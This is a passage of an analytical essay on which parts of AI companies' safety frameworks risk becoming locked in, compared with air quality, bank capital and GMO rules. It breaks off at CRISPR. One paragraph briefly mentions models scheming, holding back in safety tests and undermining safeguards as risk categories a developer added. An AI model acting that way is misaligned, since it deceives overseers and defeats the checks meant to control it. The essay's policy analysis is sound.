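# Which layers of an AI safety framework are most prone to lock-in

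## What a safety framework contains and what lock-in would mean

An AI safety framework is a document in which an AI developer sets out how it will assess and reduce severe risks from its most capable models. Typically, the developer names a few dangerous abilities, such as giving useful help with biological weapons, describes how it will test for them, and states which protections it will put in place if a model has them. Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI calls its the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind calls its the Frontier Safety Framework. These frameworks began in 2023 as voluntary promises. California now requires large developers to publish one, and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI contains similar commitments.

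The companies that wrote the early frameworks expected to revise them as they learned more. They can still rewrite some passages quickly, but other parts may already be hard to change because laws, other companies' policies and habits of thought depend on them. It matters which parts those are if the early drafts got something wrong, and there is reason to think they did. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the frameworks of twelve developers and found that a company adopting every leading practice then in use among its peers would reach 54%, triple the median.

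### Where the frameworks came from

The idea goes back to *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), a proposal from METR, an organisation then called ARC Evals that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. METR wanted each developer to settle in advance which abilities would make it unsafe to keep scaling up its models, what its current protections could contain, how it would catch early warning signs, whether it would pause if protections fell behind, and how outsiders could check that it was keeping its commitments. A developer would have to pause only if tests showed something its protections could not handle. METR hoped this condition would appeal both to people who wanted a moratorium and those who thought it too early to worry.

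METR also described voluntary policies as a testbed for later regulation. Companies could try out procedures quickly, and regulators could draw on the ones that worked, though METR added that regulators should not simply copy them.

According to *Scaling AI Safely*, by the Federation of American Scientists, Anthropic had released the first version of its policy a few days earlier with METR's help. OpenAI followed that December with its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), which it called a "living document". The Federation judged OpenAI's framework similar in structure to METR's outline, but with new terminology.

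In May 2024, around a summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen companies had agreed to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in France in February 2025. AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents, reproduces the agreement as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The agreement commits each company to set thresholds beyond which a risk becomes intolerable and, in the extreme, not to develop or deploy a model if it cannot keep the model's risks below them. The companies' approaches "may evolve", provided that they give their reasons in public.

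By December 2025 twelve companies had published a framework: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and Nvidia (METR, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, 2025). Six companies that had signed the Seoul commitments, including Mistral and Zhipu, had published none, according to METR's running list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) reports a burst of new and updated frameworks as American and European legal deadlines approached, but the five companies it names were all among METR's twelve, so the number of companies may well still be twelve. The number of documents has grown, because OpenAI (2026) published a second one in May to explain how its practices match the Californian and European requirements, while keeping the Preparedness Framework as "the foundation"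 of its approach.

### One clause in three layers

A framework contains quite different kinds of things, as a single clause can show. In the 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model reaches the "High" level for biological and chemical capability if it gives novices (people with only a basic technical background) "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create known biological or chemical threats. OpenAI measures this assistance against the tools available in 2021.

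The wording of that bar is a parameter, meaning a value or list that someone can change while the rule around it stays the same. OpenAI has changed it. In the 2023 beta, which the Federation of American Scientists quotes, a model also counted as High if it enabled an expert to develop a novel threat. The 2025 version places a similar ability one level up, under "Critical".

To help determine whether a model has crossed the bar, OpenAI runs automated evaluations on each covered model before deployment and collects the results in a report. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders, reads the report and decides whether the model has crossed the bar. It considers the test scores but isn't bound by them, and it can ask for deeper work first, such as laboratory studies or outside testing. If the model has crossed the bar, the group reviews a second report, which covers the planned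 safeguards, and sends a recommendation to the company's leadership. The leadership makes the final decision under the oversight of a board committee. Safeguards against misuse must be in place before external deployment.

The clause's architecture consists of what triggers a duty, when the duty applies and who judges compliance. Here, a finding about a model's ability triggers the duty to guard against misuse, the duty applies at release, and the developer judges its own model and safeguards. OpenAI could change any of this without changing the wording of the bar. For example, it could hand the final decision to an outside body or require safeguards before its own staff use the model. It already does something like the latter for cybersecurity, where a High rating calls for safeguards against a misaligned model before large-scale internal deployment.

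Both rest on the problem framing, which is the shared account of what the danger is and which words describe it. OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, and it looks for the source of that harm in what a model can do. It tracks a capability only if the harm is plausible, measurable, severe, "net new", and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Pistillo (2025), in *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'*, describes the general pattern as using capability levels "as a proxy for risk".

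Capability is a reasonable proxy for risk, but thresholds can be defined in other ways. The Seoul commitments also allowed companies to define them by deployment context or by estimates of risk, but METR still found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve frameworks. The Federation of American Scientists worried about harm that builds up from many AI systems acting across society, much as the emissions of many companies add up to climate change. A developer could set every capability threshold well and still not address this harm, because no single model would have the dangerous ability.

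The year 2021 shows how closely the framework's layers are connected. The date is a parameter that OpenAI could easily change to 2025. But the comparison with older tools comes from the "net new" criterion, which counts an outcome only if people could not bring it about in the same way without frontier AI. A later date would not resolve an objection to that criterion.

A rough way to sort the parts of a rule is to change one and see what else has to change. If the rest of the rule still works as written, the part is a parameter. If someone has to do a different job, or do the same job at a different time, the part is architecture. If people have to look for different evidence of danger, the part is framing.

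This does not always give a clean answer. The most important awkward case is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The Federation of American Scientists suggested that, for now, only developers of models above 10^26 floating-point operations (FLOP) should need a framework. It took the figure from a 2023 American executive order and said it should be open to change. The figure is plainly a parameter, since a legislator can raise it to 10^27 without changing the rest of the law. But the choice to count compute at all is architecture. It makes the duty depend on a property of a model (a model-level trigger), whereas another law might base it on the company's spending on AI research (an entity-level trigger).

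The Federation's proposal is also hard to classify. It offers a version of the threshold that adjusts for efficiency gains, so that a model reaching the same ability with less compute would still count. The stated number would stay the same, but what it measured would change. That seems closer to a change of architecture, even if it would pass for a technical correction. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains that it relies on legal compute thresholds, while the older Preparedness Framework does not.

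### When an arrangement is locked in

An arrangement is locked in when the people concerned would now choose a different one but keep it because it has become too difficult to change. Both conditions are necessary, because the difficulty does no harm if everyone is content, and discontented people can replace an arrangement that is easy to change. An unchanged text is therefore weak evidence of lock-in, since at least three other situations also leave a text unchanged.

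A rule may last because it works. All twelve frameworks in METR's survey include some provision for updating them. If those provisions are still there in ten years, it will probably be because people want them.

A rule may also last because nobody has got round to changing it. The 2023 beta of OpenAI's framework had "low" and "medium" risk levels. The company dropped both terms in a single edit in 2025, and explained in its change log that they had played no operational part in the work. Their survival until then looks like neglect, where a change is easy to make but nobody pushes for it for a while.

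Drift is harder to tell apart from lock-in. A rule drifts when its text stays the same but its effect changes because the world has changed. Drift becomes lock-in only if people notice the resulting gap, want to close it and find that they cannot. When OpenAI published its beta in December 2023, as Pistillo points out, its latest public model was GPT-4. A year later its newer models were well beyond GPT-4 and showed dangerous abilities that the document did not cover, such as scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims of its own. In April 2025 OpenAI added research categories for models that hold back in safety tests and for models that undermine their safeguards. These categories carry lighter duties than the tracked ones, so the repair was partial, but it shows that the list was not locked.

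Nobody can directly observe what a company or legislature would choose if there were no obstacles to change. Outsiders can check four signs, but each can mislead in a different way.

- How often the part changes. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy, from 1.0 to 3.4. A raw count like this says little about lock-in until someone sorts the edits by layer, because all eight revisions of the original could be revisions of thresholds.
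- Who must consent. OpenAI can rewrite its High threshold on its own authority, whereas a statute needs a legislature. No one in particular has the power to amend a shared vocabulary, which could make framing very easy to change or very hard.
- How many other rules depend on the part. California's law requires large developers to describe their capability thresholds and leaves the choice of threshold to them, judging by the passages that METR quotes. A company can move its bar without touching the law, but it could not easily give up having bars.
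- Whether the part survives known defects. This is probably the most telling sign, provided that the people able to fix the defect knew of it and had time to act.

OpenAI's threshold for biological capability shows why no single sign is enough to establish lock-in. Within a year of METR's proposal, the Federation of American Scientists complained that reasonable people would disagree about what "meaningfully improved assistance" meant in OpenAI's beta framework. The 2025 text says "meaningful counterfactual assistance", which helps by adding a baseline but keeps the vague adjective. A known defect therefore survived a full revision. But OpenAI needed nobody's permission to fix it, and the Federation itself conceded that the science did not yet support precise figures. Probably no one had a better wording, and OpenAI could easily adopt one if it were found. The same defect would more likely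 indicate lock-in if it were in a statute that a dozen compliance programmes relied on.

### What kind of evidence there is

Two kinds of evidence bear on this question. Theories of policy change and the history of older regulation cover decades, which is long enough to see an arrangement outlive its usefulness, but they apply to AI only by analogy. The direct evidence from AI begins only in September 2023. It consists of successive versions of company frameworks, the text of laws, the incidents of 2026 and the history of the terms in use.

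Three years is long enough to see a company rewrite its own document several times, but hardly long enough to see a legislature fail to repair a law. A law that has been in force for months offers little evidence of lock-in. Company behaviour can also be too recent to interpret. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, OpenAI announced that it needed an approach extending beyond its current Preparedness Framework. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, it was still applying that framework's Critical threshold for cybersecurity to a new model. This two-week delay is not evidence of lock-in, though a delay of two years would be considerable evidence.

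Experiments are also unlikely to settle the matter. A controlled test would have to randomly assign companies or legislatures to different designs and then wait to see which parts they could still change. METR's survey, the Future of Life Institute's index and the critiques by Pistillo and the Federation of American Scientists assess what companies have published and done, but none is such a test. A laboratory study could perhaps isolate one mechanism, such as whether people drafting a rule from a template keep the template's structure more faithfully than its numbers.

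The closest substitute for an experiment is to compare parts of the same document over the same period. If a company has revised its thresholds several times since 2023 but has never changed when its duties fall due, the speed of the technology alone cannot explain the difference, because both parts were subject to it. The comparison would not show whether the company wanted to change the part that stayed the same.

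## What theories of policy change predict for each layer

Two schemes from political science sort the parts of a policy by how easily they change. Neither matches the division into parameters, architecture and framing exactly, but both are close enough to yield predictions.

### Hall's orders of change and Sabatier's layers of belief

*Policy Paradigms, Social Learning, and the State* (Hall, 1993) separates a policy into the goals that guide it, the instruments for reaching them and the settings of those instruments. If the goal is to relieve the financial problems of old people, the instrument might be a pension and the setting would be the level of benefit. A first-order change alters only the settings, a second-order change also alters the instruments, and a third-order change alters the goals as well.

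Hall's evidence came from British economic policy between 1970 and 1989. Governments adjusted the settings at least once a year, in the budget. They changed instruments less often, for example when the Treasury began using cash limits to plan public spending in 1976. Hall describes only one change of goals, from the Keynesian priority of reducing unemployment to the monetarist priority of reducing inflation.

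Hall calls the ideas behind the goals a policy paradigm. They are ideas about what the problem is, which goals make sense and which instruments could reach them. He describes the paradigm as "embedded in the very terminology" that officials use, and thinks it is influential because they take so much of it for granted.

Inflation and unemployment rose together in Britain, which Keynesian theory could not explain, and the Treasury's forecasts failed. Governments added pay controls to the old approach. The Treasury lost authority to the Bank of England, the financial press and new research institutes, and then a party that had taken up monetarism won the 1979 election, when most government economists were still Keynesians. The paradigm changed through these failures and shifts in authority rather than through an accumulation of small adjustments. If AI policy works the same way, a company could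 revise its thresholds every few months for years without coming any closer to a new account of the danger.

Paul Sabatier's 1988 advocacy coalition framework applies a similar ordering to beliefs. It describes coalitions of officials, interest groups, researchers and journalists who try to steer policy in one field over a decade or more. Each coalition has a deep core of basic values, such as how much freedom to give up for security. Its policy core is its main positions on the field, such as whether government or the market should handle the problem. Its secondary aspects are the many practical judgements that follow, including most administrative rules and budgets.

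Coalitions revise secondary aspects fairly readily as they learn, but they defend the policy core. Sabatier expected a government programme to keep its core for as long as the coalition that created it stayed in power. He compared a change in the deep core to a religious conversion. According to Howlett and Cashore's summary in *Re-Visiting the New Orthodoxy of Policy Dynamics* (2007), he thought core values rarely change unless society itself is transformed.

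Parameters closely match Hall's settings and Sabatier's secondary aspects. OpenAI's threshold for biological capability, for example, is a setting in much the same sense as the level of a pension.

Framing is a looser match. It resembles Hall's paradigm more than his goals, because a company could keep the goal of preventing mass casualties while changing its mind about what would cause them. For example, it might shift its attention from what one model can do to what many models do together. In Sabatier's scheme, framing probably belongs in the policy core rather than the deep core, which contains values that people on both sides of most arguments about safety frameworks share, such as the badness of mass death.

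Architecture fits Sabatier's categories worst because it spans two of them. He puts who holds authority in the policy core, but treats most administrative rules, and even most revisions of statutes, as secondary. Self-assessment would then be much harder to change than an evaluation's due date, though both are part of the architecture.

Hall's category of instruments covers what triggers a duty, but it is less clear whether it covers the duty's timing or who judges compliance. In his account, a shift in who counts as an authority helps bring about a new paradigm. If he is right, self-assessment matters more than its place in the middle layer suggests. A developer that judges its own models has a large say in which surprises count as failures, so giving that role to someone else might unsettle the framing in a way that moving a deadline would not.

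Hall also warns that not every field has a full paradigm. He expects paradigms where the issues are technical and where experts or long-serving administrators run policy. AI safety is technical, but nobody has administered safety frameworks for long. The ideas that frame AI safety may therefore be looser and change more often, although Hall thinks even a metaphor such as the "war on drugs" can shape much of what a government does.

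### Why deeper parts should be harder to change

Some arrangements may be hard to change because of increasing returns, meaning that each step along a path makes the next step in the same direction more attractive. *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics* (Pierson, 2000) brought the idea from economics into political science and illustrated it with the example of an urn.

The urn starts with one red ball and one black ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats this many times. If the first draw is red, the chance of red on the second draw is two in three, and after two reds it is three in four. Once the urn holds a thousand balls, a further draw shifts the proportions by less than a tenth of a percentage point. The mix eventually settles, at almost any proportion, and the early draws have most of the influence over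 which one.

Pierson takes four sources of increasing returns from the economist Brian Arthur: set-up costs, learning, coordination with others and expectations about what others will do. All four could apply to capability thresholds:

- A developer pays once to build tests for dangerous abilities, and every further use of those tests is cheap by comparison.
- Its staff get better at running the tests and reading the results.
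- Other developers adopt similar thresholds, so outside evaluators can use similar methods at each company and have less reason to develop different ones.
- New companies expect regulators to ask for capability thresholds, so they write them too, which helps to make the expectation come true.

After a few years of using capability thresholds, switching to another approach, such as estimating the overall probability of harm, would require new tests, new skills and many parties agreeing to switch together. Thresholds could therefore become locked in even if nobody ever believed they were the best option.

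The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis, whose critique Pierson discusses, raise a good objection to this kind of argument. They say a path that looks poor in hindsight was not an avoidable mistake if people did the best they could with what they knew. They also think avoidable mistakes are rare in markets, because investors can profit from backing an option that is worse now but better in the long run.

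Pierson replies that nobody can patent a better political institution. He adds that politics has few of the mechanisms that correct errors in markets. People who dislike a law cannot simply switch to another, and it is often hard to tell whether a policy is failing or which part is at fault. Politicians have short time horizons, and the rules of most political institutions favour the status quo. People in power can also use their authority to rewrite the rules in their own favour.

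I think Pierson's reply works for laws and shared vocabulary but is weaker for a company's own framework, which the company can rewrite at any time. The point about hindsight matters less here, because an arrangement can be locked in even if it was a sensible choice in 2023.

Pierson partly supports the idea that deeper parts are harder to change. He says policies are generally easier to alter than the basic rules of formal institutions. He also argues that people's shared understandings of politics reinforce themselves, because people absorb information that fits their "mental maps" and filter out the rest. But his argument does not rank the three layers, because people can coordinate around a number as easily as around an idea.

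### Counting what depends on a part

The philosopher of biology William Wimsatt offers a more direct reason to expect a ranking. His term "generative entrenchment" describes how much of a system depends on one of its parts. In an embryo, later structures build on earlier ones, so a mutation that alters an early step is likely to disrupt many later ones and kill the animal. Evolution therefore tends to conserve the early steps. *Organizational Development as Generative Entrenchment* applies the idea to how organisations acquire their structure.

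A small calculation shows how quickly dependence can build up. Suppose that a number of other rules rely on one part of a framework, and that each of them has a 0.95 probability of still working after someone changes that part. If the rules are independent of one another, the probability that all of them still work is 0.95 multiplied by itself once for each rule:

- with 1 dependent rule, 0.95
- with 10 dependent rules, 0.95^10, or about 0.60
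- with 40 dependent rules, 0.95^40, or about 0.13

The 0.95 survival probability and the independence of the rules are both assumptions for illustration, and nobody has measured either for AI rules. Independence is especially doubtful. If all 40 rules came from one template, they might survive or fail together. If they did, the probability that all survive would be 0.95, regardless of the number of rules.

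The answer also changes with how tightly each rule depends on the part. If each rule's survival probability is 0.99 instead of 0.95, all 40 survive with probability 0.67. A law that refers to "the threshold currently in force" will usually survive a new threshold, whereas a law that copies out the old number may need its own amendment. People can also repair broken rules, which embryos mostly cannot do. The calculation gives the chance of making a change without any repairs. If repairs are needed, the difficulty of the change depends on how many there are and who has to agree to them.

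This reasoning supports the usual ordering only if more depends on the deeper parts, which is often the case. A threshold for biological capability and its associated tests and safeguards all assume that capability is the thing to measure, so a new framing could disturb all of them. But more may depend on a number that several laws have copied than on a reporting line inside one company. Framing can also last because it is vaguer than a number. A rule about "severe risk" can survive a considerable change in what people think the severe risks are.

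### Theories that predict something else

*Ideas and Policy Change*, a later response to Hall, questions whether the layers behave differently at all. It examines the distribution of budget changes at three levels of aggregation and finds similar patterns at each, with mostly marginal adjustments and an occasional large one. This suggests a single process where Hall saw separate ones. The study is only indirect evidence about safety frameworks, because a budget is a set of amounts at every level of aggregation and the study's levels are not the same as settings, instruments and goals. Still, it is a reason not to assume that a part of a framework that has barely changed in three years differs in kind from one that changes often.

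Howlett and Cashore keep Hall's idea of layers but think he had too few. They separate a policy's ends from its means and divide each into three levels (abstract, programme-level and on-the-ground), which makes six layers. From most abstract to most concrete, the ends are goals, objectives and settings, and the means are a general preference for certain kinds of instrument, the particular instruments, and their calibration. In a safety framework, "prevent catastrophe" would be a goal, "do not give novices the means to make a biological weapon" an objective, and the wording of the High threshold a setting.

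With the extra components, they find patterns that Hall's ordering misses. Small changes in settings can add up to a new policy if they all go in the same direction, as happened with farm subsidies. This contradicts Hall's finding that lower-order changes did not accumulate. The direction of revisions therefore matters as well as their layer. Ten edits to a threshold may add up to a different policy if each one relaxes it, but not if they roughly cancel out.

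The main example in Cashore and Howlett's *Punctuating Which Equilibrium?* (2007) is forestry in the Pacific Northwest of the United States. They compared the rules for federal forests with those for private ones. Because the region, population and environmental problem were the same, they looked to institutions to explain why policy developed differently.

The law governing federal land set durable objectives for protecting wildlife. Logging rules changed only gradually until researchers found that the northern spotted owl depended on old forests and was in decline. The existing rules no longer met the law's objectives, and environmental groups sued. *Translating Ecosystem Science into Ecosystem Management and Policy* (Antypas, 1998) reports that by 1991 court injunctions had almost halted federal logging in the region. *Cultural Surprises as Sources of Sudden, Big Policy Change* (Swedlow,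 2011) describes the plan that followed, which covered 24 million acres and called for a permanent 75% cut in federal timber sales.

Cashore and Howlett call the federal arrangement "thermostatic" because it kept its objective in place through a large change in the settings, much as a thermostat holds the temperature steady by turning the heating up or down. They found no such mechanism in the institutions governing private land. However, Johnson, Duncan and Spies (2007) report in *Regional Policy Models for Forest Biodiversity Analysis* that the crisis also upset policy for private owners, so the contrast should not be overstated.

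The forestry case separates how hard one part of a policy is to change from its effect on other parts, which Hall's ordering tends to conflate. A deep part can be very hard to change and, for that reason, make a shallower part change a great deal. For example, an AI law with a durable duty to keep risk below some level could cause its thresholds to change as models improved.

Swedlow thinks Cashore and Howlett give too much credit to the law and too little to the courts. The regulations required viable populations of vertebrates, and one federal judge read into them a duty to manage whole ecosystems, which Swedlow regards as considerable judicial activism. If he is right, a durable objective also needs someone outside the regulated body who is willing to enforce it, and a company that judges its own compliance has no such enforcer.

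Drift is another difficulty for Hall's ordering. James Mahoney and Kathleen Thelen's 2010 theory of gradual institutional change covers drift and two other processes that leave the old text in place. In layering, people add new rules without removing the old ones. In conversion, people put an existing rule to a new use. For example, a court might begin to treat a company's voluntary safety framework as the standard of reasonable care.

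Mahoney and Thelen also predict where each kind of change will occur, based largely on whether opponents can veto it and how much discretion people have in applying the rule. Strong vetoes lead to layering where discretion is low and to drift where it is high. Where vetoes are weak, reformers can replace a rule that leaves little discretion or convert one that leaves a lot. A statute that takes a legislative majority to change should therefore drift and accumulate additions, while a company's framework should be open to replacement or conversion.

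These processes make the evidence harder to interpret, whether a policy appears stable or appears to be changing. Howlett and Cashore cite Jacob Hacker's complaint about studies that found policies to be stable without asking whether the problems they addressed had changed. Layering may also look like healthy revision when in fact nobody could remove the old rule. OpenAI added a second framework in 2026 and kept the first, but it could have rewritten the first, so the addition does not show that anything was blocked. Hall, in *Historical Institutionalism in Rationalist and Sociological Perspective*, calls explaining institutional change "intrinsically difficult" for theories meant to explain why institutions have lasting effects.

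Thomas Schelling's work on coordination gives a reason why even a bare number might be hard to change. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), he asked people where and when they would go to meet someone in New York if the two could not communicate. Many chose Grand Central Station at noon. Each person expected the other to think of it, even though nothing made it the best meeting place. Schelling called such a solution a focal point.

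A regulatory number can work in the same way. Several legislatures might agree that a threshold is out of date and still keep it, because each would prefer a different replacement and the old number is the only one they all expect the others to accept. The threshold would then survive for reasons that have little to do with why it was chosen. The 10^26 FLOP threshold is an obvious candidate. But a focal point matters only where several parties benefit from using the same number, so this effect should be much weaker for a threshold that one company sets for itself.

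### Four predictions

The theories disagree in ways that documents and cases can help to settle.

1. Within a single company's framework, parameters should change most often, architecture less often and framing least. This is what Hall and Sabatier lead one to expect. If companies have changed their triggers, deadlines and judges as often as their thresholds, the ordering is wrong or at least does not apply to documents with a single owner.
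2. Across companies and laws, the number of outside rules that depend on a part, and how tightly they depend on it, should predict its persistence better than its depth does. This follows from Wimsatt's argument, with some help from Pierson and Schelling. A number that several laws have copied should outlast a piece of architecture that only one company uses. If legislatures update such numbers easily while companies struggle to change their own procedures, depth matters more than dependence.
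3. Where many parties must approve a change, old wording should stay in place while people add rules around it or its effect drifts. Where one body can act alone, it should replace the wording or put it to a new use. Thresholds should move a long way at once only where a durable objective has an outside enforcer, as in the federal forests.
4. Framing should change after failures that the existing vocabulary cannot explain, and along with a shift in who counts as an authority. Howlett and Cashore's work suggests an alternative, in which many small edits in one direction produce a new framing without any crisis. The two accounts differ over what should come first, so the order of events can help to decide between them.

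## How the layers fared in older regulation

Three older sets of rules have existed long enough to show which of their parts lasted: American air quality standards, which began in 1971, international rules on bank capital, from 1988, and the European Union's law on genetically modified organisms, from 1990. Science, finance and technology have changed a great deal since. Regulators have repeatedly changed the numbers in the air quality standards, while the best-known number in the banking rules has outlasted most of the rules around it. This difference counts against any theory that ranks the layers by depth alone.

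### Air quality limits

The Clean Air Act requires the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to limit the concentration of common pollutants in outdoor air. Each limit has four components: the substance to measure, the averaging period, the level, and a statistical rule for deciding whether an area has exceeded that level. The table lists the main limits that protect health, taken from EPA's *Timeline of Ozone National Ambient Air Quality Standards (NAAQS)* and *Timeline of Particulate Matter (PM) National Ambient Air Quality Standards (NAAQS)*. Ozone limits are in parts per million (ppm) and particle limits are in micrograms per cubic metre. PM10 and PM2.5 are particles of up to about 10 and 2.5 microns.

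| Year | Ozone | Particles |
|---|---|---|
| 1971 | 0.08 over 1 hour, for all photochemical oxidants | All suspended particles: 75 annual, 260 daily |
| 1979 | 0.12 over 1 hour, for ozone alone | – |
| 1987 | – | PM10: 50 annual, 150 daily |
| 1993 | Kept | – |
| 1997 | 0.08 over 8 hours | PM2.5: 15 annual, 65 daily |
| 2006 | – | PM2.5: 15 annual, 35 daily |
| 2008 | 0.075 over 8 hours | – |
| 2013 | – | PM2.5: 12 annual, 35 daily |
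| 2015 | 0.070 over 8 hours | – |
| 2020 | Kept | Kept |
| 2024 | – | PM2.5: 9 annual, 35 daily |

According to Legal Planet's *Evolving Air Quality Standards* (2023), the early ozone figures are hard to compare because the 1971 limit covered photochemical oxidants in general. The rise from 0.08 to 0.12 in 1979 was therefore partly a change in what officials measured. The figures since 1997 are easier to compare, and every change has tightened the limits. The ozone limit has fallen by about an eighth, the annual PM2.5 limit by 40% and the daily PM2.5 limit by 46%.

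The EPA's daily PM10 limit has stayed at 150 micrograms per cubic meter since 1987. The agency changed the statistical rule attached to it in 1997, but a federal appeals court struck down the revision in 1999, and the 1987 version stayed in force. The EPA then kept the limit in its reviews of 2006, 2013, 2020 and 2024.

The EPA has also changed parts of the rules deeper than the level. It replaced total suspended particles with PM10 and later added PM2.5. By the rough test of what else has to change, this was a change of architecture, because officials had to collect different samples. It also changed the framing somewhat by moving attention to smaller particles.

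The method of setting a separate limit for each pollutant has barely changed. In July 1997 the EPA published new ozone and particle standards on the same day, but as two separate rules. In December 2020 it decided to keep both sets of limits, and published the two decisions separately, within two weeks of each other. The closest thing to an exception was a joint review in December 2024 of the limits that protect the environment from nitrogen oxides, sulphur oxides and particles, but each pollutant still had its own limit afterwards.

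The list of pollutants has been fairly stable too. The EPA added lead in 1976, after environmentalists sued, and withdrew its standard for hydrocarbons in 1983. The list now has six pollutants.

Regulators could reasonably treat pollutants together. EPA's *History of Ground-level Ozone Standards* names vehicle exhaust and industrial emissions as major sources of the chemicals that form ozone, and the same exhaust contains other pollutants on the list. People also breathe these pollutants as a mixture. But a separate limit for each pollutant gives officials a simple test, and the EPA could not abandon this method by itself because the Act requires it. The method may have lasted because it still has support or because it is hard to change, and we can't tell which from the revision history.

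There is better evidence on another part of the system, the rule that the EPA must ignore cost when it sets a limit. Industry groups and some state governments challenged the 1997 standards in court. According to EPA's *History of PM Standards*, the Supreme Court upheld the agency's authority in 2001 and made clear that the EPA may not consider cost. Some of those concerned plainly wanted a different rule but could not get one unless Congress changed the law, while others, such as health groups, had strong reasons to keep the existing rule.

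The levels were much easier to change, though outsiders often had to press for it. The Act requires the EPA to review each standard every five years, but 14 years passed between the ozone decisions of 1979 and 1993, and nearly 11 between those of 1997 and 2008. The American Lung Association sued in 1991 because new research suggested harm at concentrations that the standard allowed. The EPA kept the standard in 1993 and replaced it in 1997.

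A decision to keep a number is also weaker evidence of support than it looks, because the support may come only from the people running the agency at the time. The EPA kept its ozone limit in 2020, judging that it protected public health with an adequate margin of safety. It kept its particle limits in the same month, but reconsidered them under a new administration and cut the annual PM2.5 limit by a quarter in 2024.

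### The 8% rule in banking

Bank capital is roughly the money that a bank's owners stand to lose before its depositors do. In 1988 the Basel Committee, a group of central banks and supervisors from ten leading economies and a few others, agreed that internationally active banks should hold capital worth at least 8% of their risk-weighted assets by the end of 1992:

capital ÷ (sum of each asset × its risk weight) ≥ 8%

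The risk weights matter as much as the 8% minimum ratio. A bank that lends 100 million at a weight of 100% needs 8 million in capital. At a weight of 50%, it needs only 4 million, although the minimum ratio is the same.

The Committee has rebuilt most of the rules around this ratio, as the Bank for International Settlements' *History of the Basel Committee* recounts:

- In 1996 it added a capital requirement for market risk, such as losses on traded shares and currencies. For the first time it let banks use their own models to calculate part of their requirement, subject to strict standards.
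- In 2004 it published Basel II, which added reviews by supervisors and public disclosure to the minimum requirements, and widened the use of approaches that needed a supervisor's approval.
- In 2010, after the financial crisis, it published Basel III. Banks now had to hold extra layers of capital, called buffers, and enough cash to survive 30 days of stress. They also had to meet a leverage ratio, which compares capital with all of a bank's assets and ignores risk weights.
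- In 2017 it set an output floor, which limits how far a bank's own models can reduce its capital requirement.

The total minimum stayed at 8% of risk-weighted assets under both Basel II and Basel III, but its content changed considerably. Basel III raised the part that had to be common equity, the form of capital that absorbs losses most reliably, from 2% to 4.5%, and added a buffer of 2.5% on top of the 8%. Risk-weighted assets also covered more kinds of risk than in the 1988 version, which counted only credit risk, the risk that borrowers do not repay.

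So a number can outlast the rules around it. But the 8% minimum doesn't fit the definition of lock-in very well, because regulators who wanted banks to hold more capital got it. They could keep the 8% and change the risk weights, the definition of capital or the buffers.

It is hard to tell how far the 8% figure lasted because it was difficult to change. The 1988 accord aimed partly to stop differences in national requirements from giving some banks a competitive advantage, and a common figure served that aim well. Virtually every country with internationally active banks adopted the accord, so a new figure would have meant amending a great many national rules. The Committee has since grown to 45 institutions in 28 jurisdictions. But those members agreed on buffers, liquidity rules and a leverage ratio, which were surely harder to negotiate than a change from 8% to 10%. Keeping the familiar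 number may have made the rest of the package easier to accept, or perhaps nobody much cared about the number once other parts of the rules could serve the same purpose.

The use of banks' own models looks more like lock-in. Banks have an interest in models that make their assets look safe. At the height of the financial crisis many people lost faith in the ratios banks reported, and the Committee's own studies found worrying variation in how banks calculated their risk-weighted assets. The Committee still took until 2017 to agree on the output floor, nine years after Lehman Brothers collapsed and 21 years after it first allowed internal models. Even then, the Committee limited the benefit of using internal models rather than abolishing them.

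By 2017 large banks had built the models and trained staff to run them, and supervisors had learned how to approve them. Investments like these make an arrangement hard to leave. But the Committee also wanted capital requirements to follow risk closely, which models can do better than a short list of fixed weights, and this was probably part of why it was reluctant to ban them.

The framing of the problem broadened but kept its old core. Before the crisis, the rules dealt mainly with whether each bank had enough capital for the risks on its own books. Basel III added a buffer for system-wide credit booms and extra requirements for banks whose failure would endanger others. This is roughly what Hall's account would predict, since the change followed a failure the existing rules had not prevented. Yet risk-weighted capital is still the central measure, and the Committee describes the leverage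 ratio as a complement to it.

### A trigger based on technique

European law on genetically modified organisms (GMOs) is the clearest of the three cases of technology overtaking a trigger. In 1990 the European Union defined a GMO as an organism whose genes have changed "in a way that does not occur naturally" through mating or the ordinary reshuffling of genes, and attached lists of techniques to the definition. The Belgian Biosafety Server's *Biosafety worldwide* describes this as a choice to regulate the use of certain techniques. A developer therefore had to consider how it had made a plant before considering what the plant was like.

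The EU replaced the 1990 directive in 2001 but kept almost the same definition. *Directive 2001/18/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2001) requires a risk assessment and authorisation for each GMO, and its developer has to label, trace and monitor it. An annex exempts organisms that breeders produce by mutagenesis, which means changing a genome without inserting foreign DNA. When the EU wrote the exemption, breeders mostly caused mutations at random and picked out the useful ones. Inf'OGM, a French site critical of GMOs, traces the wording to national governments in the Council, which classed mutagenesis as genetic modification and then exempted it. They also added a recital, an explanatory passage at the start of the directive, stating that the exemption was for techniques with a long safety record.

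In 2012 Emmanuelle Charpentier and Jennifer Doudna described CRISPR, a tool that can cut a genome at a chosen place. Breeders could use it to make precise mutations quickly, but it was unclear from the text whether this was the exempt kind of mutagenesis or a new technique that needed authorisation.

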